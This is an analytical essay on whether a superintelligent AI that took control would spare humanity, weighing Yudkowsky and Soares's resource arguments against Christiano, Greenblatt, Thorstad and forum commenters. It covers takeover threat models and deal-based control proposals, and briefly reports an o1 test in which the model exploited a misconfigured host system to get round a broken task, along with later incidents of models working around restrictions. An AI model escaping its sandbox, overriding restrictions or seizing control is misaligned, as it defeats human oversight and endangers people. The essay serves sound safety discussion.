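A patient AI might lose only a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity, but it would still need a reason to accept that loss. In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire behind the luxury-goods group LVMH, who then had about $170 billion. Earth gets 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks for it. (He had about $165 billion in July, according to Fortune (2026), so the stranger would now be asking for $75.)

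The comparison still holds even though sunlight is a kind of income and the $77 is a share of Arnault's wealth. If Arnault earned 5% a year on his fortune, the same fraction of his income would be $3.86 a year. A promise to pay that amount every year forever is worth about $77 today.

### The argument it answers

Arnault is a counterexample to the assumption behind the size argument, that an agent with a great deal won't bother to take a little more. Yudkowsky expects that powerful minds in general, like Arnault, won't by default give up even a tiny fraction of their wealth for a goal that doesn't interest them.

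Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that Arnault has never done any good, and he agrees that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one. Yudkowsky has far less money, but he could also buy a $77 Lego set if he wanted one. Each man's wealth is almost no help in predicting whether he will buy the cookie or the Lego set.

Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI spent some of its vast resources more or less at random, Earth would be unlikely to benefit. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion payments. There are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on, so any particular stranger would almost certainly get nothing.

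That rules out generosity arising by chance, but an AI's motives wouldn't be drawn at random from everything it could want, because humans feature so prominently in its training.

### Stones, sugar and 800 gigawatts

Yudkowsky and Soares use more ordinary examples in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly anyone could keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, but almost nobody does. Most people could also put out enough sugar to give the nearest anthill more energy than it needs, but they don't.

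Readers can check these examples against their own behaviour more easily than the Arnault example, but they don't match the size of the request. A spoonful of sugar a day costs perhaps $2 a year, or one part in 20,000 of a $40,000 income. Earth's fraction of the same income would be about two thousandths of a cent a year, and nobody has experience of deciding whether to give up so little. Most people are probably put off feeding ants by the bother rather than the money, and a superintelligence would have plenty of attention to spare.

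So the examples show that people ignore cheap things they don't care about. They give little evidence of what someone who cared very slightly would do if acting took no effort. Sparing humanity would still take an AI some effort, since it would have to steer its collectors and their waste heat around Earth for as long as people lived there.

Sparing humanity would also be more like not building over an anthill than like giving ants sugar. Human builders often build over anthills without disliking ants, though they sometimes move the nests of a species they have decided to protect. The low cost of moving a nest makes that decision easier to carry out, but it isn't the reason for it.

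Yudkowsky and Soares also say the AI won't spare the 800 gigawatts needed to keep 8 billion people alive unless it cares about that outcome, or its consequences, more than about anything else it could achieve with that power.

An AI could satisfy this rule even if it cared far more about other projects than about humans. Suppose it wants to prove theorems and each watt yields equally many proofs. Then 800 gigawatts would yield about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the proofs it could get from the Sun's whole output. The AI would spare that power if it valued human survival more than that fraction of its proofs, even if it valued the rest vastly more than humanity. If theorems got harder to find as it went along, the last 800 gigawatts would yield even fewer proofs, and an even weaker motive would be enough. This is the same inequality as before, *w* > *c*, except that *c* here covers only the energy in people's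 food, not the delay.

The words about consequences also matter, because an AI that doesn't care about people could still keep them alive if it expected to benefit.

### Arnault's charity

When Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers complained about his choice of Arnault as the example. A commenter called Zack pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Zack agreed that this implies nothing about superintelligences, but he thought an example should fit the point it is meant to illustrate.

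Another commenter estimated Arnault's giving at about $100 million, or around 0.1% of his wealth (closer to 0.06% if his fortune is $170 billion). $100 million is about 1.3 million times as much as $77. If an AI gave away 0.06% of its resources, it could preserve an intact Earth about 600,000 times over, even at Greenblatt's upper figure of a billionth of its resources each time.

Arnault chooses which causes he gives to. According to a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, an earlier version on Twitter made the same point about Bill Gates. It acknowledged that Gates gives to charity, but said that he gives for his own purposes and wouldn't give the money to you. Yudkowsky replaced Gates with Arnault because he expected people to fixate on the philanthropy, which they did anyway. On reflection, the commenter thought Yudkowsky should have kept the paragraph about Gates.

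It probably should have. It grants that rich agents give things away but leaves open whether an AI would choose humanity as one of its causes. An AI with a giving budget like Arnault's could support hundreds of thousands of causes that each took as many resources as sparing Earth. Humanity could easily be one of them, but only if the AI cared about something closely connected with living people.

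An AI might also lack some of Arnault's reasons for giving. One commenter described his gifts, such as money to rebuild Notre-Dame, as the usual way members of an elite signal status. An AI that controlled the world would have nobody to impress, unless it had rivals or expected to meet aliens.

### Keeping what one already has

Unlike the stranger who asks Arnault for a gift, humanity would be asking to keep something. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested a different story, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and grows it until it makes $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 a year as a pension so that you don't starve. The commenter expected that the real Arnault would agree, but that a superintelligence might not.

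The story is a fairer picture of humanity's position, because people did build the AI and would die without what they were asking for. It is persuasive because most people think that founders deserve something, that taking is worse than not giving, and that nobody should starve over $77. An AI that held none of these views would find only that paying the pension left it with $77 less. It might have picked up such views from human writing, but then the argument would rest on its having a motive to spare people rather than on its enormous income.

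Another commenter observed that humans already exist, so an AI can't avoid choosing what happens to them. This is a good reply to the arithmetic about random spending, which treats humanity as one of countless things the AI might never think of. A superintelligence would certainly notice 8 billion people on the planet it was using, but it could still clear them away with as little thought as a builder gives to trees on a building site.

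One commenter suggested asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. The commenter's idea was that an AI might one day meet alien superintelligences, and that they would be slower to trust it if it had destroyed its own creators for a trivial gain. By sparing humanity, the AI could show that it can be trusted while giving up few resources.

Others doubted that aliens would draw this conclusion. Humans can't punish a superintelligence, so its harming them is little evidence of how it treats partners who can retaliate. The first commenter replied that an AI couldn't be sure how others would judge it, or whether they would see it as equally defenseless. This is speculative, but it would give the AI a reason to spare humanity. That reason depends far more on what the AI expects of strangers than on the size of the Solar System.

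### Other claimants

Giving $77 to each of 8 billion people would cost Arnault about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune. One commenter thought the real reason he refuses strangers is that he couldn't pay them all, and that an AI wouldn't have the same problem because there is only one Earth. The commenter added that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

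Another commenter answered with a parable. Humans beg GPT-100, a remote descendant of today's AI models, to spare Earth. It tells them they are only one of its many predecessors. If it gave them an Earth, every GPT-99 would want one too, then every GPT-98 and GPT-97. Those AIs have achieved far more than humans did, so it would rather help a struggling GPT-89. It reminds the humans how little they did to preserve Neanderthals or chimpanzees. If it needs humans for research, it can simulate them as they were in 1999, using far less energy than a real planet would.

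The number of claimants matters less than the parable suggests. A million of them could each have as much sunlight as Earth receives for less than 0.05% of the Sun's output. The Sun could supply about 2.2 billion claimants at that rate, although an AI population that copied itself freely might reach that number. A more troubling problem for humans is that GPT-100 has charitable motives but doesn't rank humans very high.

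A commenter objected that humans are special because they invented writing and industry and built the first AIs. Those achievements make humans historically unusual, but an AI would protect them for that reason only if it valued that history, and perhaps only if records and simulations of it weren't enough.

GPT-100 also says that humans set aside land for national parks only where it was cheap, and mostly for their own pleasure. A commenter replied, correctly guessing that Earth's share of the planets' mass is no larger than the parks' share of Earth's land. Earth makes up 0.2% of the mass of the eight planets, while parks cover a few per cent of the land. Others argued over whether the parks' land would be worth much if people could build on it.

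Mass is a poor measure of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. An AI that had just taken over would have all its factories on Earth, so for the first few years it would be setting aside the most useful land it had. People do sometimes give up resources to preserve other species, such as by creating parks, but they choose which places to preserve and the animals have no say.

### Selling something to the AI

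People might hope to earn their sunlight by working for the AI or selling it things. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault might even enjoy the cookie enough to pay $77 if he had to, but he wouldn't pay that much while he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere.

People usually reply by citing the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

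| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours for 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is greater in buns. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it gives two buns for each hot dog, which is a good trade for both sides.

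Freedonia saves one hour out of 26 by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields and farming them itself, it would do better to take them, and Ricardo's law would still be true. The law compares trading with not trading, assuming both countries continue to exist. It doesn't cover conquest, or guarantee that what a country produces is worth the land and food its people need. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, though in many cases their work no longer paid for their hay.

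By a rough estimate, growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of light. At one-third efficiency, an AI could turn that light into 3.3 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run two or three of today's large AI chips. To justify using the light for food, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than those chips, and a superintelligence would presumably have much better ones. Earth receives about 22 million watts of sunlight per person, so to justify leaving the whole planet intact, each person would have to be worth more than several thousand chips.

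A commenter critical of Yudkowsky replied that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that strong countries usually trade with weak ones instead of invading them. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it has no reason to, because it would lose a little and gain even less. The commenter argued that, similarly, an AI that could kill humans while losing little still wouldn't do so unless it gained more than it lost. It would face human resistance and break laws, and other AIs might come to fear it, while it would gain some atoms that it could easily find elsewhere.

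The critic is right that losing little by killing people is no more a reason to kill them than losing little by sparing them is a reason to spare them. This argument has some force while people and other AIs can still resist, and an AI might decide against attempting a takeover because of it, but it has much less force after a takeover. An AI in full control would have little resistance to fear, and it would gain the use of a whole planet and an earlier start in space, which matter far more than the atoms in human bodies. It could also kill everyone without attacking anyone, just by letting its industry grow.

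Even if an AI were willing to trade, people might not keep much for long. A commenter asked how dogs could own property in a human society without losing all of it to fraud, and suggested that humans among superintelligences might need a basic income to make up for their bad bargains. But an AI would provide that income only if it wanted people to have it.

### The critics' main complaint

Zack's larger complaint was that Yudkowsky had chosen weak opponents. The essay didn't address Christiano's view that an AI might care slightly about people. Zack thought that anyone arguing honestly against an idea should answer its best advocates, and that readers should trust a writer less for leaving out counterarguments to keep a public message simple.

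A defender of the essay divided Yudkowsky's case into three claims: people will build superintelligence, it won't value humans for their own sake, and it will kill them. The essay is aimed at people who accept the second claim but deny the third. Christiano doubts the second claim, so the essay wasn't aimed at him.

Both seem to be right. If an AI has no reason to keep people alive, its wealth won't save them, and the replies about charity, pensions and national parks don't change that. But the comparison with Arnault assumes an agent with no interest in the stranger, so it doesn't show how likely an AI is to have no interest in humans. Arnault's own behaviour is weak evidence that an AI would have some interest, since he spends far more than $77 on causes that are minor to him. But he is a human who grew up among other people, and an AI might not share his willingness to spend on such causes.

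The essay's title added to the confusion. After complaints that it overstated what the essay showed, the people who had reposted the essay changed it to the present one, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A commenter suggested putting "unaligned" before "superintelligences", but an unaligned AI could still care a little about people, so the Arnault comparison supports only the narrower word "indifferent".

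## Whether the AI's goals could be satisfied with less than everything

An indifferent AI gains from Earth's sunlight and rock only if it has a use for them. If one power station were enough for everything it wanted, it would be no better off with the whole Sun. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his case depends on the assumption that at least one superintelligence would go after all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts.

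### What a billionth is worth to different AIs

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Let *R* be the power an AI controls.

- A capped goal, min(*R*, *K*), rises until the AI has an amount *K* and then stops.
- A linear goal, *R*, rises equally with every extra watt.
- A logarithmic goal, ln(*R*/*R*₀), rises equally with every doubling beyond a starting amount *R*₀.
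- A goal that levels off, *R*/(*R* + *K*), keeps rising for ever but never reaches 1.

The capped goal is satiable, and the other three are resource-hungry.

Suppose the AI could have the whole reachable universe but gives up a billionth of it to spare Earth. The table below uses Ord's power figures, where *R*₀ is humanity's present use and *K* is the Sun's output.

| Goal | Share of its value lost |
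|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻⁹ |
| Logarithmic | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Levelling off | 10⁻²⁹ |
| Capped | none |

The logarithmic goal has a total value of ln(3.3 × 10³³), or about 77, and the AI loses a billionth of one unit by sparing humanity. An AI with this goal would have 40% of that total once it had captured the Sun. With the goal that levels off, the AI holds 10²⁰ times as much power as *K*, so it is within 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum and would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity.

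An AI can have a goal that requires a lot of resources and still lose almost nothing by sparing Earth. The loss depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful to it.

### One unsatisfied goal among many

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's goals will probably be resource-hungry overall, even if most of them are satiable. People, for example, will fight for air when they lack it but don't stockpile oxygen canisters when they have enough. The wish to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, so someone with both desires can always use more resources.

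Suppose an AI's utility is the sum of many capped goals and one linear goal. Once the capped goals are fully satisfied, more power can add utility only through the linear goal, so the AI uses all further power as if that goal were its only one, however little weight it has.

Yudkowsky expects training to produce at least one resource-hungry goal. He thinks a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. Even if each of a hundred goals had only an independent 5% chance of being resource-hungry, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was.

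But the same arithmetic applies to goals that favour people. If each of the hundred goals also had a 5% chance of favouring the survival of living humans, the AI would almost certainly have at least one that did. Yudkowsky thinks even slight caring is hard to produce, so he would put the chance for each goal far below 5%.

An AI with both kinds of goal would have to weigh them against each other. Suppose it has a hundred equally weighted goals, of which 99 are fully satisfied and the last is linear in resources. If it gives up a billionth of its resources, it loses a billionth of that last goal, or 10⁻¹¹ of everything it values. It would leave humans alone if it had any reason to do so that counted for more than that. If the last goal levelled off as in the table, a reason worth 10⁻³¹ would be enough.

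So a single unsatisfied goal is enough to make an AI take Earth if it has no reason to leave people alone, but even a slight reason to leave them alone could outweigh that goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity with chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them, because people also want land and wood. But the people who clear the forests are often not the ones who care about chimpanzees, and many of them need the land badly, so the example doesn't clearly show slight concern losing to slight gains. An AI in sole control would itself weigh any concern for humans against the gain from taking Earth, and that gain would be a far smaller part of what it had.

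### Buying more certainty and more defence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with one simple, satiable goal would find uses for unlimited resources. If its only goal were to paint a particular car red, it could spend more energy checking that the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

The extra checking seems to give the AI only a very weak reason to take more resources. If it is already certain to within one part in a trillion that the car is red, all the remaining galaxies together can add at most a trillionth to the value of its goal. If each extra unit of checking helps less than the one before, the last billionth of its resources is worth less than 10⁻²¹ of the goal's full value. The AI would use that last billionth if it had no reason not to, but almost any such reason would outweigh the benefit.

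Defence could matter much more, because the AI might face an enemy with comparable resources. The supplement gives the example of distant aliens who arrive millions of years from now. Suppose the AI's chance of beating them is *R*/(*R* + *A*), where *R* is the AI's resources and *A* is the aliens' power. If the two are equally powerful, giving up a billionth of its resources lowers the AI's chance of winning by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a quarter of what an AI with a linear goal would lose. If the aliens have only a thousandth of the AI's power, the loss falls to about 10⁻¹².

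If an AI that wants one red car expects a serious rival, it could value resources almost as much as an AI that wants galaxies, because it would need resources to defend the car. Nobody knows whether such rivals exist. Humans would be a more immediate concern, because they could repaint the car.

### Whether AIs content with enough would last

Some designs avoid the search for ever more certainty. A satisficer accepts any plan it judges good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best plan available. A satisficer that wanted a red car could check once that it had one and then stop.

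Yudkowsky objects that building a maximiser may also count as a good enough plan. A very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might do so to avoid work. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, or rewrite its own code to make itself less lazy.

This shows only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. Whether it would depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. It also has a reason to be careful, since a successor with slightly different goals might take away the little it wants. But it would have to be careful every time. If each of its projects had an independent 1% chance of producing a maximiser, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 projects without producing one.

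Yudkowsky also makes the less technical argument that AI companies have no use for an easygoing AI that hides in the woods. They advertise systems that will cure cancer and ageing, which he thinks no easygoing mind could do. If OpenAI stopped at an easygoing system, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. He compares this with human history, in which many individuals lived contentedly in huts while the species kept spreading and inventing.

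As an example of what training for hard problems produces, he cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The evaluators asked it to break into a program and retrieve secret text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. In October 2026, Anthropic reported similar behavior in a set of incidents on real websites, where its models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

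These cases are good evidence of persistence but much weaker evidence that AIs will want unlimited resources, because o1 was trying to get one piece of text and was finished once it could read it. A company could profitably sell an AI that worked relentlessly on each job and then stopped. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argues that businesses would prefer an AI that admits when it can't reach a goal by ordinary means. The commenter expects an AI limited to reasonable, unsurprising actions to be almost as effective as one that would do anything to reach its goal.

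Yudkowsky fairly argues that we can't tell much about whether an AI would take a star from how modest today's systems seem, because they have never had the chance. He compares them to an unambitious friend who lives quietly but has never been offered a button that would let him change the whole world.

### Game programs that stop trying

Yudkowsky's other example of tenacity is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. He says people could build a version that gives up a pawn or two when it is certain to win, but it would be no simpler to build.

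Several commenters replied with examples of programs that behave this way. One cited HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex and that its developers trained only to maximise its chance of winning. Another described the professional Go player Michael Redmond's videos of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo playing against itself. The winning side might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left, then play carelessly and win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The careless moves don't make victory any safer, but the program gains nothing from winning by more.

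Researchers have described the same behaviour in Go programs. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) explains that AlphaGo's successors receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so they maximise their chance of winning and ignore the margin. *SAI* (2019) describes a test in which two strong amateurs examined 40 games without knowing which program had won each one. They found no wasteful moves by the winner in 11 of the 20 games won by Leela Zero, which plays only to win, and in 18 of the 20 won by SAI, which was set to seek high scores. Leela Zero nevertheless won more games overall.

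Rewarding a Go program only for its score can make it weaker. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), such a program might prefer a small chance of an enormous win to a near-certain win by half a point.

These examples show that great ability doesn't always lead an AI to take as much as it can. Stockfish chooses moves by an evaluation that keeps rising as its advantage grows, while AlphaGo's reward doesn't increase with its margin of victory. AlphaGo's reward is also very simple, so it needed no special design to stop maximizing its lead in the endgame.

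But the Go program KataGo also supports Yudkowsky's claim that one small unsatisfied goal is enough. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives its utility for a final score difference *x* as

±1 + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first term is plus 1 for a win and minus 1 for a loss. In the second, *x*₀ is KataGo's current expected score and *b* is the width of the board. The second term decides how KataGo plays once the win is safe, and the designers added it partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games. On a full-size board, an extra point near the expected score is worth about 0.013, so KataGo would give up about 0.7 percentage points of its chance of winning to gain that point.

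A small addition to the same formula would stop KataGo from pursuing a particular point. If its designers added a third term worth 0.02 for leaving the opponent one chosen point, KataGo would leave that point whenever the win was safe. The commenters discussed a similar change to Stockfish, which would have it give up a pawn whenever its lead was above 20 and would stay above 15 afterwards. The commenter who proposed this thought it would work, but said it would take extra code and might not survive in a program that could improve itself.

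An AI can also lose a game by being careless when it is ahead. In one attack on KataGo, the opponent set up a position in which KataGo was far ahead. KataGo estimated that its chance of winning was about the same whether it moved or passed, so it passed. The opponent passed too, which ended the game, and won through a quirk of the scoring rules. An AI that learned from such defeats might keep fighting after it seemed to have won, to make sure of the win rather than to gain a bigger margin.

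A program that doesn't try to win by as much as possible also gives its opponent nothing to rely on. AlphaGo gives up points that no longer affect the result, wherever they are on the board. Humans would benefit from similar behavior by an AI only if it had no use for the things they needed to survive.

### From useful resources to taking everything

Instrumental convergence is the claim that power and resources help with almost any goal, and that most intelligent agents will therefore seek them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that people use it to support far stronger conclusions than they have shown. Even if resources help with most goals, most agents might not pursue them, because agents have several goals at once. Agents that do pursue resources might stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity.

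Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He says that anyone who argues that AIs will disempower humanity has to show that the AIs will care so little about the consequences that they accept them.

He also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. It can move to shutdown, which it can never leave, or to rooms that contain several states. Turner and colleagues prove that, among all the ways to distribute any given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favour a room with more options as favour shutdown. For example, if the agent can settle in any of four states, including shutdown, then shutdown has the highest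 reward in only a quarter of the arrangements.

Thorstad replies that designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the theorem would imply that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Hardly anyone would expect adding Dreamland to make a real AI safe, so counting arrangements seems a poor way to predict what a real AI will do.

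He adds that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training likewise makes some values much more likely than others.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is convincing, but Soares's argument about energy doesn't depend on the theorem. It assumes only that an AI has a use for more energy and no reason not to take it. Thorstad expects AIs to have such reasons, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. This shows that GPT-4o could identify the right answer, but not that a superintelligence would act on it.

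His doubts also apply mainly to whether a takeover would happen. If an AI has already taken over, any scruples it had weren't strong enough to prevent that. They could still be strong enough to make it spare people afterwards, because an AI might gain a great deal by taking over but only a billionth more by using up Earth.

### Language models with modest wants

Experiments on language models provide little evidence about what a superintelligence would want, but they show that a limited instruction doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two models to keep one or two quantities near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and random changes pushed the level up or down. The model lost points when the level was more than 10 units above or below the target.

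The models often did well for tens of steps, but in some runs they then began adding more and more, far past the target, even though their scores showed that this made things worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions rather than responding to the results. They tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and now old, with ten runs each. The results are therefore better evidence of unreliable control than of a hidden goal of getting more.

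Some AIs may have unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests that the most likely example is an AI that wants high scores on its tasks. Developers can give it a high score without changing the version of the model that people use. The 2026 proposal compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger doesn't make someone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

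Redwood Research proposes that developers find an outcome that the AI likes about as much as a 99% chance of the best thing they could cheaply give it. They would then provide that outcome on every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. An AI that wanted only things they could cheaply give it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 99% multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it is 80% confident that they will, the threshold is about 79%.

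The proposal has trouble with mixed goals. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, the ambitious part may determine what the AI does once the easy part is satisfied, much as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about oxygen. The AI might also hide what it wants. Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when the proposal's author offered it deals.

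The method could make a takeover less likely, but it stops being reliable once an AI is almost sure of success. It also gives the AI no reason to protect people once it has control.

### Satisfied AIs that start on Earth

An AI could want only a tiny fraction of the universe and still destroy everything people need. If one galaxy were enough, it would leave about 20 billion others alone, but it would begin in the Milky Way. If one solar system were enough, it would most likely use ours, and it might see humans as competitors for it.

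Even an AI that wanted much less could be fatal to humanity. Suppose an AI wants only 10¹⁶ watts, one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output, and generates it on Earth from nuclear fuel. The waste heat would warm the planet by about 6 degrees. An AI satisfied with one ordinary power station would do no such damage, as long as it didn't also want to guard the station against every conceivable threat.

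The AI could collect the same power in space instead, but its first factories would be on Earth, and moving them early would take time and planning. If its goal is capped and it doesn't mind waiting, it would lose nothing it values by moving them. But if it is also indifferent to people, it would have no reason to move them, and even a small saving in effort could be enough for it not to spare humanity. Similarly, a mining company that has all the copper it wants will restore the hillside only if the law requires it or somebody at the company cares.

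Goals that can be fully satisfied would still improve humanity's chances if the AI had even a weak motive to keep people alive. Once it had met such goals, sparing people would only require working around them, whereas an AI with a linear goal would have to give up something it wanted.

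## How weak a motive could be and still save humanity

Arnault could spend $77 on anything if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would spend it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano agrees that an AI would have to want humanity to survive, but he argues that a very slight desire would be enough.

### Christiano's argument from small costs

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity. If he is right, even a tiny preference for or against humans would influence the AI more than that gain. In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that the debate should be about whether an AI would have such a preference, and complains that Soares hardly discusses this.

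He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so a billionth is about $100,000, perhaps one professional's salary. He expects people to spend far more than $100 on causes such as preserving the environment and respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI's weak motive to spare humanity could come from its training on human writing, hope that someone who wants humans alive will reward it, or caution about how other powerful beings might respond.

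Christiano compares the AI's position with the way people treat weaker creatures in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). People kill cows for a substantial gain, but he thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one. He estimates that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources ($100 million a year) to protect what weak creatures want. If he is right, an AI unwilling to give up a trillionth of its resources to spare humanity would have to care about weaker creatures less than a millionth as much as people do.

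One commenter there thought people were a worse example than Christiano believed. The commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Wishing a creature well is different from wanting its kind to continue. But the commenter would presumably still object to killing every living chicken for a negligible gain, which is closer to the choice an AI would face.

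### Caring slightly and giving a slight share

A commenter under Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argues that an AI could care slightly about humans and still give them nothing. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even someone who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, which leaves out apples if they rank tenth.

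The commenter applies this to Earth, supposing that the AI would have to give up colonising one galaxy to preserve it. That galaxy may be a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it has about a hundred billion stars, and the AI might easily prefer them to 8 billion people.

Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means that an AI would give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for humans, and would still do so after learning how much it had. He calls the attitude to apples a slight preference instead, and agrees that the vastness of the galaxies could outweigh it.

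There are two kinds of weak motive, and only one follows the rule *w* > *c*, where *w* is the share an AI would give up for humanity and *c* is the share it would lose by sparing it.

- With a fixed-fraction motive, humans live if *w* > *c*, however rich the AI is.
- With a fixed-value motive, the AI values human survival as much as some number of stars, *S*. If it could otherwise have *N* stars, humans live if *S* > *cN*.

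A motive that sounds generous can fail badly under the fixed-value rule. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star as a gain of 1,000. The deaths of 8 billion people would then be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. By Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies go out of reach, a year's delay loses at least 200 billion stars. The AI would therefore accept a delay of

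8 million ÷ 200 billion = 4 × 10⁻⁵ years, or about 21 minutes

That uses the lowest number of stars in Ord's range. With the highest, the AI would wait 13 seconds. Nobody could move humanity into shelters or scan everyone's brain in that time.

The same AI would leave humans the Sun, because it values one star no more than a thousand lives. It would kill them only to avoid the delay at the start. The table gives the smallest motive of each kind that would be enough to spare humanity for different delays, again using the lowest number of stars.

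| Delay | Fixed fraction needed | Fixed value needed, per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.07 stars |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 stars |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25 stars |
| 7 years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 175 stars |

Under the fixed-value rule, a larger universe makes things worse for humanity because a delay loses the AI more stars, although people often cite the size of space as a reason for hope. If the AI could never leave the Milky Way and a month's delay lost it the same share of the stars there, it would lose about two stars. An AI that valued humanity at 8 million stars would then wait. If it could expand into the whole reachable universe, it would refuse to wait.

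Another of Greenblatt's commenters estimates how much computation an AI would give up by keeping people alive. The commenter assumes that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second, and that each person needs 100 times their own weight in equipment. In one second, the matter needed to keep one person alive could then perform about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equates to 3 billion years of work by all of today's computers. The commenter concludes that no flesh-and-blood humans would remain after a takeover. But for all 8 billion people, that matter comes to 64 billion tonnes, or about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. The number of operations would matter to an AI with a fixed-value motive, while one with a fixed-fraction motive would consider the share of available matter instead.

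A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay draws a similar distinction between caring a little and caring enough. If an AI would pay only a dollar for your survival, you die once air and food become expensive in an economy that is taking Earth apart. The commenter adds that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy person to an otherwise identical world, but this preference doesn't show how much the AI would give up to get that world.

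### Whether an AI would think in fractions

Several of Greenblatt's critics find the fixed-fraction motive unnatural in a superintelligence. One compares it to scope insensitivity, the human tendency to respond in much the same way to a problem whether it affects a thousand people or a million. This critic thinks a mind that generalised the habit would be much worse at many other things, so training would tend to remove it. Another accepts that people sometimes care in relative terms, but doesn't expect this of an AI trained by rewarding results.

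Greenblatt answers that an AI might care about more than how matter ends up arranged. If it cared only about that, it would have no reason to favour humans, who merely happened to be using the matter first. But people often have other motives. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone took such a small share of what people had.

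His example is good evidence that minds can have motives of this kind, but it doesn't quite describe a willingness to give up a fixed fraction. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. An AI willing to give up at most that share would spare Earth if it had to give up one galaxy to do so, but would destroy Earth if it had to give up 30. Most people who refused to kill everyone for one galaxy would surely also refuse for 30, because they object to the killing itself. An AI with the same objection would be much safer than one with a fixed limit, though it would also have been less likely to take over.

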